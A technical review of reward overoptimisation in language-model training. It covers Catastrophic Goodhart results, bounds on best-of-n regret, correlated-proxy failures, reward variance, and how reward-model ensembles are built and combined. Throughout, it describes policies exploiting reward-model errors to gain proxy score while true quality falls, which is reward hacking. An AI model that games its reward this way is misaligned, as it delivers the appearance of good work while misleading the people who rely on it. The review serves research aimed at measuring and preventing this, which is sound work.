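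Reinforcement learning can reach rare responses more easily than best-of-n sampling, because it can raise their probability directly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty outweighs the gain from doing this depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they become larger. In the paper's model, the proxy score is the sum of the response's true value and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. Power laws have this property, and the normal and exponential distributions do not.

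Their first theorem concerns a starting policy whose proxy scores are heavy-tailed. However high a target for the average proxy score, and however small a limit on the KL divergence, some policy meets the target within the limit. The proof constructs one. To add c points to the average, the new policy gives responses that score above t a total probability of c/t. These responses contribute at least (c/t) × t = c. If their original probability was p, the cost in KL divergence is roughly

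(c/t) × ln[(c/t)/p].

With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t increases. For c = 1, two example tails give these costs:

| Score threshold t | KL cost if p = t⁻³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if p = e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.68 nats |
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy behaves normally 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise produces a response with an enormous score. If the true values are light-tailed, a policy this close to its starting point cannot be much better than it was, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true value stays where it began. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Another theorem covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, if the true value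 has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises it without limit.

Similar results hold when a system accepts any response whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence. The theorems prove that bad policies with high scores exist, but do not prove that PPO will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence. They consider training that holds the divergence near a fixed target more vulnerable.

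To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. The policy would almost never write this sequence. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02.

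This is evidence against extremely heavy tails in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the researchers measured scores rather than errors. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold reward should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation for the fall is that errors depend on response quality. The responses that the proxy overrates most may score highly because of features that make them worse, such as padding when a reward model favours length.

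They give a small example of how dependence can do harm even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from average, whether good or bad. For the middling responses in between, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Accepting only responses with a proxy score above 1 gives an average true value of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers it to 0.34, because about 97% of the responses that pass are now middling ones with large positive errors. (Kwa and colleagues say that the average tends to 0 as the threshold rises further. It actually tends to 1, since the better middling responses need less luck to pass, but it still cannot grow without limit as it would with independent errors.)

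### Average error and error after optimisation

In each of these examples, researchers measure a reward model's error on one distribution of responses, but optimising a policy against the model produces responses from another. Whatever form the errors take, a small average error on the first distribution limits the error on the second only if the two are close enough.

Let Δ(y) be the error in the score of response y, let π₀ be the starting policy, and let ε² be the average of Δ² over the starting policy's responses. To find the average error under another policy π, weight each of the starting policy's responses by π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

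average |Δ| under π ≤ √(C × ε²),

where C is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the responses that π writes. If π confines itself to a hundredth of the starting policy's responses and keeps their relative frequencies, C is 100, and the average error can be ten times ε.

For best-of-n sampling, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 when n is large. The reward model that overrates one response in 10,000 by 5 points has ε² = 25/10,000, so ε is only 0.05. At n = 16 the bound is 0.14. At n = 10,000 it is 3.5, and the actual average error is about 3.2 because best-of-n sampling returns an overrated response 63% of the time. The actual error is therefore close to the worst case when the reward model's errors are concentrated on the responses it scores highest.

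Wen and colleagues list *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) among the works with pessimistic conclusions about imperfect reward models. Its subtitle is "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with a better policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a result of this kind for methods that sample from a fixed starting policy and use a reward model to choose a response. The reward model may have any average squared error ε² on the starting policy's responses, and C may be any attainable value of at least 16. For every method there is then some combination of true reward and reward model for which a policy with coverage C or less beats the method by at least

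¼ × √(C × ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and C = 400, the shortfall is at least 0.25, which is a quarter of the range if true rewards run from 0 to 1. More computation cannot remove it, because the reward model lacks the information needed to tell which high-scoring responses are good. The theorem concerns the worst case for each method, so it does not predict a shortfall of this size for a typical reward model.

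Huang and colleagues also show why the choice of n matters so much. Their upper bound on the regret of best-of-n sampling has two terms. The first is proportional to C/n and falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second is √(n × ε²) and rises with n, because a larger sample includes more responses that the reward model overrates. They prove that in some cases the regret does grow like the second term, up to logarithmic factors. The best n depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and are unknown to the developer.

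Huang and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, so they needed no gold model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they had the small language model Phi-3-Mini answer with best-of-n sampling at n = 8,192. With a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the share of correct answers was 5.6% lower, in relative terms, than for the policy's ordinary answers. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, it was 13.1% higher. They then tried an alternative that limits how strongly the procedure can favour rare responses. With the smaller reward model, this gave a gain of 0.9%, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the larger one, the gain was 12.4%, not clearly different from the 13.1% under best-of-n.

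The same reasoning applies to a correlation between proxy and true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when everyone drives normally. A policy that maximises average speed blocks the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway moves freely, and the cars waiting to join never arrive.

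They prove a lower limit on the true improvement. If the correlation on the starting policy's responses is ρ, and each reward is measured in its own standard deviations on those responses, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², equals C − 1. Under the normal-noise model, 75% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.71. Best-of-4 sampling then has a guaranteed true gain of 0.32 standard deviations, but beyond about n = 12 the correlation alone no longer rules out a loss. With independent normal noise there would be no loss at any n, so whether a loss occurs depends on where the errors lie, which the correlation does not measure.

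Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a proxy reward from a small reward model and measured its true reward with a larger one. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, although the proxy correlated with the true reward at the start. Training with the best KL penalty they tried raised it to 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The chi-squared penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty when a response becomes far more likely than it was under the starting policy, so it should be better at discouraging rare responses that the proxy overrates. But the difference between the two results is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, so this experiment does not establish that the chi-squared penalty gives a higher average reward.

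Two reward models can be equally accurate on the starting policy's responses but make very different errors on the optimised policy's. Eisenstein and colleagues observed such disagreement between reward models that performed similarly on held-out data.

### Correct rankings that teach slowly

Even a reward model that makes no ranking mistakes can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy writes a good and a poor answer to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.505 and 0.495. Both rank the answers correctly, but at the start of training the first shifts the policy towards the good answer 100 times as fast as the second. A KL penalty also limits how far the smaller gap can move the policy. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the ideal policy favours the good answer by about 22,000 to 1 under the first model and 1.1 to 1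 under the second.

Razin and colleagues measure how much a reward model's scores differ across the responses that a policy writes to one prompt. Their measure, reward variance, is the variance of those scores, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. PPO and other policy-gradient methods adjust each response's probability according to how its score compares with the average, so the adjustments are tiny if all the likely responses score almost the same.

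The researchers prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward, whether proxy or true, by a given amount. The bound grows in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts, so a thousandfold reduction in variance makes the bound ten times as large. The proof also shows that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly, because a small gradient at the start would not be enough to establish the bound.

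Multiplying every score by 100 would fix the two-answer example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling does not help when a reward model's scores vary mostly across responses the policy rarely writes. They use this to show that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, because it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses while keeping them in the right order. There is also an almost completely inaccurate reward model with which the true reward rises quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than everything else, even though it orders the rest wrongly.

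For the same reason, the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. For example, one reward model might give a high score only to good response A, and another only to good response B, with both giving the same low score to everything else. A policy that already writes A fairly often learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes B.

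These two results assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. They also concern how fast the policy improves. With unlimited training and no penalty, the perfectly accurate model would eventually produce the better policy. For best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

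To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a publicly available reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model and trained five proxies on its preferences. The share of training prompts with responses from the policy itself ranged from 0% to 100% across the five proxies. The remaining prompts had responses from other models, taken from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth proxy was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged. They optimised the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that works much like GRPO.

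| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed version of the gold model | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

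Training on the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold model itself. The advantage was temporary, since with longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

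Across the six proxies, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward after one pass. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These results don't clearly separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy, because the five trained proxies rank in the same order on variance and on accuracy on the policy's responses, so either could explain their results. Only the squeezed model ranks differently on the two, and the researchers built it to have high accuracy and low variance. The experiment shows that low variance can slow training, but not how often it explains why one ordinary reward model works better than another.

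A second experiment used four published reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that led to the highest gold reward depended on the starting policy and was not always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. Gold reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate, and high variance speeds up learning from a reward model's errors as well as from its correct scores.

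Razin and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models could make a flat reward signal less likely, since one model may separate responses that another scores alike. But averaging can also shrink the spread of scores, because disagreements between the models partly cancel.

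## How an ensemble is built and its scores combined

An ensemble combines the scores that several reward models, called its members, give to the same response. Builders hope the members make different mistakes, so that when one overrates a response, the others do not. How well this works depends on how builders make the members differ and on the rule for combining their scores.

Researchers used ensembles in preference learning before they applied preference learning to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They usually computed the reward by putting the outputs of three networks on a common scale and averaging them. Each network learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement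 and as large as the full dataset. Some comparisons appeared several times in a sample, and about 37% (1/e) did not appear at all. The researchers held out the same fraction of the data to validate each network.

Christiano and colleagues also used the ensemble to decide which pairs of clips to show people. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and chose the ones on which the networks' predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation, and it made the results worse on some tasks. Work on language models also uses disagreement between members, to lower the scores of responses they disagree about.

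### Members trained separately

The simplest way to make members differ is to change the random seed for fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues trained five members on the same data with the same settings. The seed determined only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the comparisons. Because the members share a pretrained network, they form a finetune ensemble.

Resampling the data for each member, as Christiano and colleagues did, adds another difference between members, but each one trains on only about 63% of the distinct comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because training on less data makes each member less accurate.

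*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* reported disappointing results from ensembles and suggested that the members' shared pretraining might be the cause. Eisenstein and colleagues later varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed set the network's starting values and the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build pretrain ensembles, with five different pretrained networks, and finetune ensembles, with one pretrained network and five fine-tuning seeds. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses from the same 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue.

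Members can also come from different model families. The gold reward in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, for example, is the average of the scores from a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model. Their pretraining differs, and no new pretraining is needed because other organisations have already done it. However, independently developed reward models may use different scales, and the one with the widest spread of scores then dominates the average.

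A finetune ensemble of k members needs k fine-tuning runs. Coste and colleagues point out that this takes little compute compared with pretraining one larger reward model. A pretrain ensemble also needs k pretraining runs, which usually take far more compute. Eisenstein and colleagues published their 15 pretrained networks so that others could build on them. Scoring a response takes the same compute with either kind of ensemble, because every member must score it. With five members, best-of-n sampling takes 62,500 scorings per prompt at n = 12,500, the largest n that Coste and colleagues tried.

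### Members that share a network

Separate members also take up a lot of memory. Storing ten independently parameterised reward models based on Gemma-2B takes roughly 90 GB, according to *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024). During PPO, the policy and the value function need memory too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues could not run PPO with even three separate reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), so they tested two designs in which the members share most of their parameters.

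The design that takes less compute gives one network several output layers, or heads. Each head is a linear layer that turns the network's final internal representation of a response into a score. In Gemma-2B that representation has 2,048 numbers, so each head has about 2,000 parameters, and ten heads add about 20,000 to a network of more than 2 billion. The network processes each response once, and the heads add almost no time. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used three heads on a network of 1.3 billion parameters and took the lowest of the three scores. Their multi-head model needed one pass through the training data, whereas they trained three separate ensemble members for three passes each, or nine in all.

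The drawback is that the heads may end up almost identical. If the network is fixed, finding the best linear head for a set of comparisons is a convex problem, so different heads cannot get stuck in separate local optima. Heads trained for long enough on the same data will therefore tend to agree wherever the data determine the answer, whatever their starting values. Training the network together with the heads, as Ahmed and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did, does not remove the problem, because every head still depends on the same representation. *RewardUQ* uses small multilayer heads on a fixed network and adds a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting point. The comparisons outweigh this penalty where they strongly favour certain scores, but the heads keep their initial differences elsewhere, where an ensemble ought to be uncertain.

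Zhang and colleagues' other design gives each member a small adapter as well as its own head. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of rank 8 contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in W. The adapter lets each member change how the shared network processes a response, as well as how it scores the final representation.

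Adapters alone did not work well, because the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the whole network with several heads on one preference dataset, then froze it and trained each member's adapter and head on a separate dataset of human preferences. Because the adapters change the intermediate results, each member needs its own pass through the network to score a response. However, memory has to hold only one copy of the large matrices.

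Random starting values may not make the adapters different enough. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated their own uncertainty poorly, and suggests a lack of diversity as the reason. Its method therefore rewards diversity during training. If all the adapters were copies, a matrix made from their weights would have a low rank, meaning few independent directions. Maximising the rank directly is computationally intractable, so the method maximises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Another term stops the weights from growing just to raise the norm. Even with different weights, the adapters can still make the same mistakes.

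Monte Carlo dropout gets several scores from a single network by switching off a different random selection of its units each time. *RewardUQ* includes a version that applies dropout just before the final layer, so only that layer has to run again for each new score.

### Merging members into one model

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and then average their weights to get a single reward model. This model needs no more storage or inference compute than one member. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) notes that an ensemble of k models with p parameters each needs k × p parameters, while their weight average needs only p.

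Averaging the members' weights can work much worse than averaging their scores. For example, suppose two small networks each have two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight and then by an outgoing weight, and the network's score is the sum of the two results. In one network, both of the first unit's weights are 1 and both of the second unit's are 0. In the other, these values are swapped between the units. Both networks return the input unchanged, so the average of their scores is correct. But averaging their weights makes all four weights 0.5, so each unit contributes a quarter of the input and the merged network returns only half of it.

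Shared pretraining largely prevents this, because corresponding units begin with the same role and fine-tuning changes them only a little. *WARM* relies on the observation that reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network are linearly mode connected, meaning that the weights on a straight line between two members also work well. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) finds that the internal features of a weight-averaged model line up with the average of the members' features, which helps to explain why merging can approximate an ensemble. Simple weight averaging does not work for pretrain ensembles, because their members' units are not aligned in this way. Merging also discards the members' individual scores, so rules that depend on them, such as taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement, are no longer available.

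In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train several "experts" inside a single model and then merge them. They begin with a language model and copy some of its feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, into eight experts, producing a mixture-of-experts model. One expert is always active with a weight of 0.75, and for each word a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven to share the remaining 0.25. After training the model on preferences, they average the experts' parameters to recover an ordinary network. The always-active expert keeps its weight of 0.75 in this average, and they use 1,000 comparisons from the training data to decide how to divide the rest among the other seven. The merged layer is therefore mostly the always-active expert, since an equal division would give each of the others under 4%. Fu and Xue describe the merge as an approximation inspired by ensembles,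 and note that an expert's share of the average need not equal its influence on the score.

They also measured the resources these designs require with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The scoring times are for batches of 32 responses on the same GPU.

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch | Relative to one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | about 1 hour | 382 ms | 1.00 |
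| Four separate members | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms | 4.04 |
| Mixture of experts, not merged | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms | 2.39 |
| Mixture of experts, merged | about 2 hours | 382 ms | 1.00 |

The fourfold slowdown applies to a single GPU. With four GPUs, the members could score a batch in parallel, but the total computation would stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues count the parameters in the other designs. In the table below, M is the size of the shared or copied network, L the size of a head and A the size of an adapter. The number of passes follows from how each design works.

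| Design with k members | Parameters to store | Passes through the network per response |
|---|---|---|
| Separate members | k(M + L) | k |
| Several heads | M + kL | 1 |
| LoRA adapters | M + kL + kA | k |
| Weight average | M + L | 1 |

### Centring the scores

Each member's scores for a prompt x include that member's own arbitrary constant, C(x). These constants don't affect how the mean ranks responses to the same prompt, because they average to a single constant shared by all the responses. They can affect rankings by the minimum or median, because the member with the lowest constant can determine every minimum, and the member with the middle constant can determine every median.

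Large constants in members' scores can even reverse the effect of a penalty for disagreement. Suppose one member gives responses A and B scores of 1.0 and 1.2, and another, whose constant is 100 points higher, gives them 101.0 and 100.8. Without the extra 100 points, the members agree on A and differ by 0.4 on B. With them, both responses have a mean of 51, but A's scores have a variance of 2,500 and B's have a variance of about 2,480. Subtracting half the variance therefore puts B about 10 points ahead of A, even though B is the response the members disagree on.

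Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the sum of each pair's scores removes this freedom. With it, the training loss is:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + γ(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

Here γ is a small positive number. The loss form shown is from *RewardUQ*. *Helping or Herding?* prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero. If the two scores sum to s, adding C to both changes the sum to s + 2C, so the penalty is zero at C = −s/2. One model scored the two beach summaries 1.4 and 0.4, and another scored them 101.4 and 100.4. After this shift, both models score them 0.5 and −0.5.

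The coefficient γ has to be small because a prompt may have more than two responses. Three responses with scores of 2, 0 and −2 form pairs with sums of 2, 0 and −2. Adding a constant to the scores cannot make all three sums zero, so a strong penalty would also push the scores closer together. The penalty also applies only to training pairs, so the members may not stay centred on new prompts. For best-of-n sampling, each member's scores can instead be centred exactly by subtracting their average over the n responses.

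*RewardUQ* describes centring as a crucial step that researchers often overlook. Without it, arbitrary constants inflate the standard deviation that many methods use to measure uncertainty. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, do not have this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues combined such models without adjustment.

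Comparing the gaps between two responses' scores can show whether an ensemble's members differ by more than a constant. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) computed r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) for each of ten reward models with a shared base and measured how much the result varied between models. If the models had differed only by constants, the variance would have been zero for every pair, and it was not. The paper concludes that the models had learned different preferences. They may have, but the gaps would also vary if all ten ranked every response identically and some used a wider scale.

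### Rules for combining scores

Suppose that k members have been centred and give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, with mean m and standard deviation s. The common aggregation rules are:

- mean: m
- median: the middle score
- minimum: the lowest score
- mean minus standard deviation: m − βs, often with β = 1
- mean minus variance: m − λs²

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the first four, with β = 1. Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum (which they call worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus λ times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). They used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling.

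In this example, five members score response A at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. They score response B at 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 4.0, so the last member overrates it. The table also includes a version of B that all five overrate, at 3.8, 3.9, 3.7, 3.8 and 4.0, and a response C that four members score high and one scores low, at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.5.

| Rule | A | B, overrated by one | B, overrated by all | C |
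|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.44 | 3.84 | 1.70 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.80 | 3.80 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.70 | 3.70 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.16 | 3.74 | 1.10 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.62 | 3.83 | 1.52 |

When only one member overrates B, the mean picks B over A and every other rule picks A. Averaging cuts one member's error to a fifth, but a policy can offset this by producing responses that the member overrates even more. Coste and colleagues therefore do not count the mean as a conservative rule. When all five members overrate B, every rule picks B because the members do not disagree.

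Response C shows that using the minimum score can be too cautious. Four of the five members score C a full point above A, but using the minimum rules it out because of the fifth member's score. Coste and colleagues warn that the minimum can reduce performance for this reason. Its advantage is that it overrates a response only if every member does.

A simple example shows the trade-off between using the minimum score and using the median, if the members' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five members has a 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of bad response. The minimum is too high only if all five overrate it, which happens in 0.001% of cases. The median is too high if at least three do, which happens in about 0.9%. If each member also has a 10% chance of underrating a good response, the median is too low in about 0.9% of cases, but the minimum is too low in 41%, because one low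 score is enough.

The minimum also tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores for a response follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of ten 1.54. With five members, taking the minimum is similar to subtracting slightly more than one standard deviation from the mean, though it is more sensitive to a single low score.

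The two penalty rules each require choosing a coefficient. In the example, the variance rule picks A over the first version of B only if λ is above about 0.27, and the standard-deviation rule does so only if β is above about 0.36. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. With λ = 0.2, the variance rule picks B, but it would pick A if every member's scores were twice as large. A value of λ that works for one ensemble may therefore be too small or too large for another, even if both rank all responses the same way.

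### The limit set by shared errors

The gain from adding members depends on how correlated their errors are. The earlier noise model treats a reward model's score as the gold score plus independent normal noise. The following calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, extends that model to an ensemble that averages its members' scores.

Let each member's noise have variance σ², and let the noise of any two members have correlation c. The variance of the sum of k noise terms contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of cσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

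σ²(c + (1 − c)/k).

It is as if each member's noise had a shared part with variance cσ² and a private part with variance (1 − c)σ². Averaging shrinks the private parts but leaves the shared part untouched. As before, accuracy is 1 − arctan(noise/σ_r)/π, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the gold scores and "noise" is now the standard deviation of the averaged noise. If σ = σ_r, a single member is 75% accurate, and the ensemble's accuracy is:

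| Correlation between members' errors | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% | 86.6% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80.9% | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 79.0% | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| 0.8 | 76.1% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 76.8% |

Five members raise accuracy from 75% to 87% if their errors are independent, but only to 76% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, no number of members can raise accuracy past 77%. An ensemble whose members' errors have correlation c can do no better than 1/c members with independent errors, however many members it has. For c = 0.8 that limit is 1.25 members, so adding a sixth or tenth would improve accuracy very little.

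The formula also shows why it is hard to tell whether resampling the data helps. Suppose resampling lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.7 but raises σ² by 10% because each member is trained on fewer distinct comparisons. With five members, the noise variance of the mean goes from 0.84 to 0.836 times the original σ², so the lower correlation barely outweighs the higher variance of each member.

Under the same assumptions, a developer can estimate the correlation c between two members' errors from how often the members agree. If each is 75% accurate, the share of comparisons in which they choose the same response is 1 − arccos((1 + c)/2)/π, which is 67% when their errors are independent and 86% when c = 0.8. Measuring agreement requires no human labels, but the developer must know the members' accuracy. The estimate applies only to the responses in the test, and errors may be more correlated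 on the responses an optimised policy produces.

Correlated errors also make disagreement understate uncertainty. The members' scores differ only because of the errors they don't share, so the spread between them averages about σ√(1 − c). For c = 0.8 this is 0.45σ, less than half of each member's actual error. A penalty based on that spread will be too small, and it will be zero for errors that all the members share.

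However an ensemble is built, its members share some errors. Heads on one network all miss whatever that network fails to represent. Members of a finetune ensemble share the errors of their pretrained network. Members of a pretrain ensemble still train on the same comparisons, so they can all learn the annotators' habits, such as the Anthropic crowdworkers' liking for web links that did not work. Correcting that error requires different labels, for example from people who check the links.

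## What ensembling changes on held-out comparisons

On held-out comparisons, an ensemble may match the human choice more often than its members do, and disagreement between its members may show which predictions are likely to be wrong. Published accuracy gains are mostly small, and few come from tests against human labels. Disagreement predicts errors better than chance, though often only weakly.

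### Gains in accuracy

If every member of an ensemble scores the same response higher, that response also has the higher mean, median and minimum score. Combining scores with these rules can therefore change a prediction only when the members disagree. Suppose two reward models are each 76% accurate and score the same response higher in 90% of pairs. Both are right on 71% of pairs and both are wrong on 19%. Averaging their scores gives an accuracy between 71% and 81%, which exceeds 76% only if the average is right on more than half of the pairs on which the models disagree.

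Ramé and colleagues tested how much averaging two reward models' scores improves accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries. These summaries came from different language models than the training summaries. A large language model, PaLM-L, labeled the pairs, so the test measures agreement with PaLM-L rather than with people. The researchers paired reward models in four ways: two checkpoints from one training run, two runs with the data in different orders, two runs with different learning rates, and two runs that started from different checkpoints of the supervised model. The averaged scores were usually more accurate than either model's alone, but all the accuracies, single or combined, were close to 76% and differed by less than one percentage point.

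With 92,000 comparisons the margin of error is about ±0.3 points, so a gain of half a point is probably real. But under the noise model used earlier for correlated errors, two members with independent errors would raise accuracy much more, from 76% to about 81%. A gain of half a point implies a correlation of about 0.88 between the members' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of members would reach only 77%. Part of the correlation comes from mistakes in the test labels, which count as errors for both members. A single larger reward model, which Ramé and colleagues used as a control, was 80.1% accurate on the same pairs.

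In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai and colleagues report larger gains on one of two datasets. Each ensemble had five LoRA adapters.

| Reward model and data | Source of labels | One fully fine-tuned model | Five adapters | Five adapters trained to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, about 350 million parameters, Reddit summaries | A larger reward model | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
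| Llama 2 7B, Anthropic helpfulness dialogues | People | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The gain of 2.5 to 3.5 points on the dialogues is the clearest evidence here that an ensemble can agree with people more often. But the comparison changes both the number of models and the number of parameters trained. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 7 billion parameters, while the five adapters together have 1.25% as many. Adjusting fewer parameters can reduce overfitting by itself, so a single adapter might have achieved some or all of the gain. The extra point from training the adapters to differ could also be chance. If two models disagreed on 400 of 2,000 test comparisons, for example, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy would be about ±2 points.

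The adapters are also trained jointly, on a loss that depends on their average score. One adapter can offset another's errors during training, so the ensemble behaves more like one model with several parts than like five independent models.

Zhai and colleagues also report that the ensembles lowered the expected calibration error, from 0.515 to 0.485 in the best case. These figures are weak evidence about calibration, because the paper's formula bins comparisons with the preferred response always listed first and doesn't add copies in the reverse order.

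Ensemble members from different model families should share fewer errors than members from the same family. *BaseReward* (2025), which develops reward models for images as well as text, combined a model built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with one built on InternVL3 8B. With each model weighted by its accuracy on validation data, the ensemble scored 82.3 on RewardBench and 72.9 on RM-Bench. The paper describes the improvement over individual models as substantial on both text and image benchmarks. The weighting probably contributed little. If weights are proportional to accuracy, models with accuracies of 80% and 76% receive weights of 51% and 49%, which is almost a plain average.

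### Wrong labels in the training data

Averaging scores does little to correct mistakes in the training labels when every member learns from the same labels. Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, trained two reward models, and compared averaging their scores with averaging their weights. Averaging the scores reproduced more of the swapped labels than averaging the weights. The weight-averaged model was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, about equal or better on ordinary validation pairs, and slightly better on summaries from other language models, where all the accuracies were near 71%.

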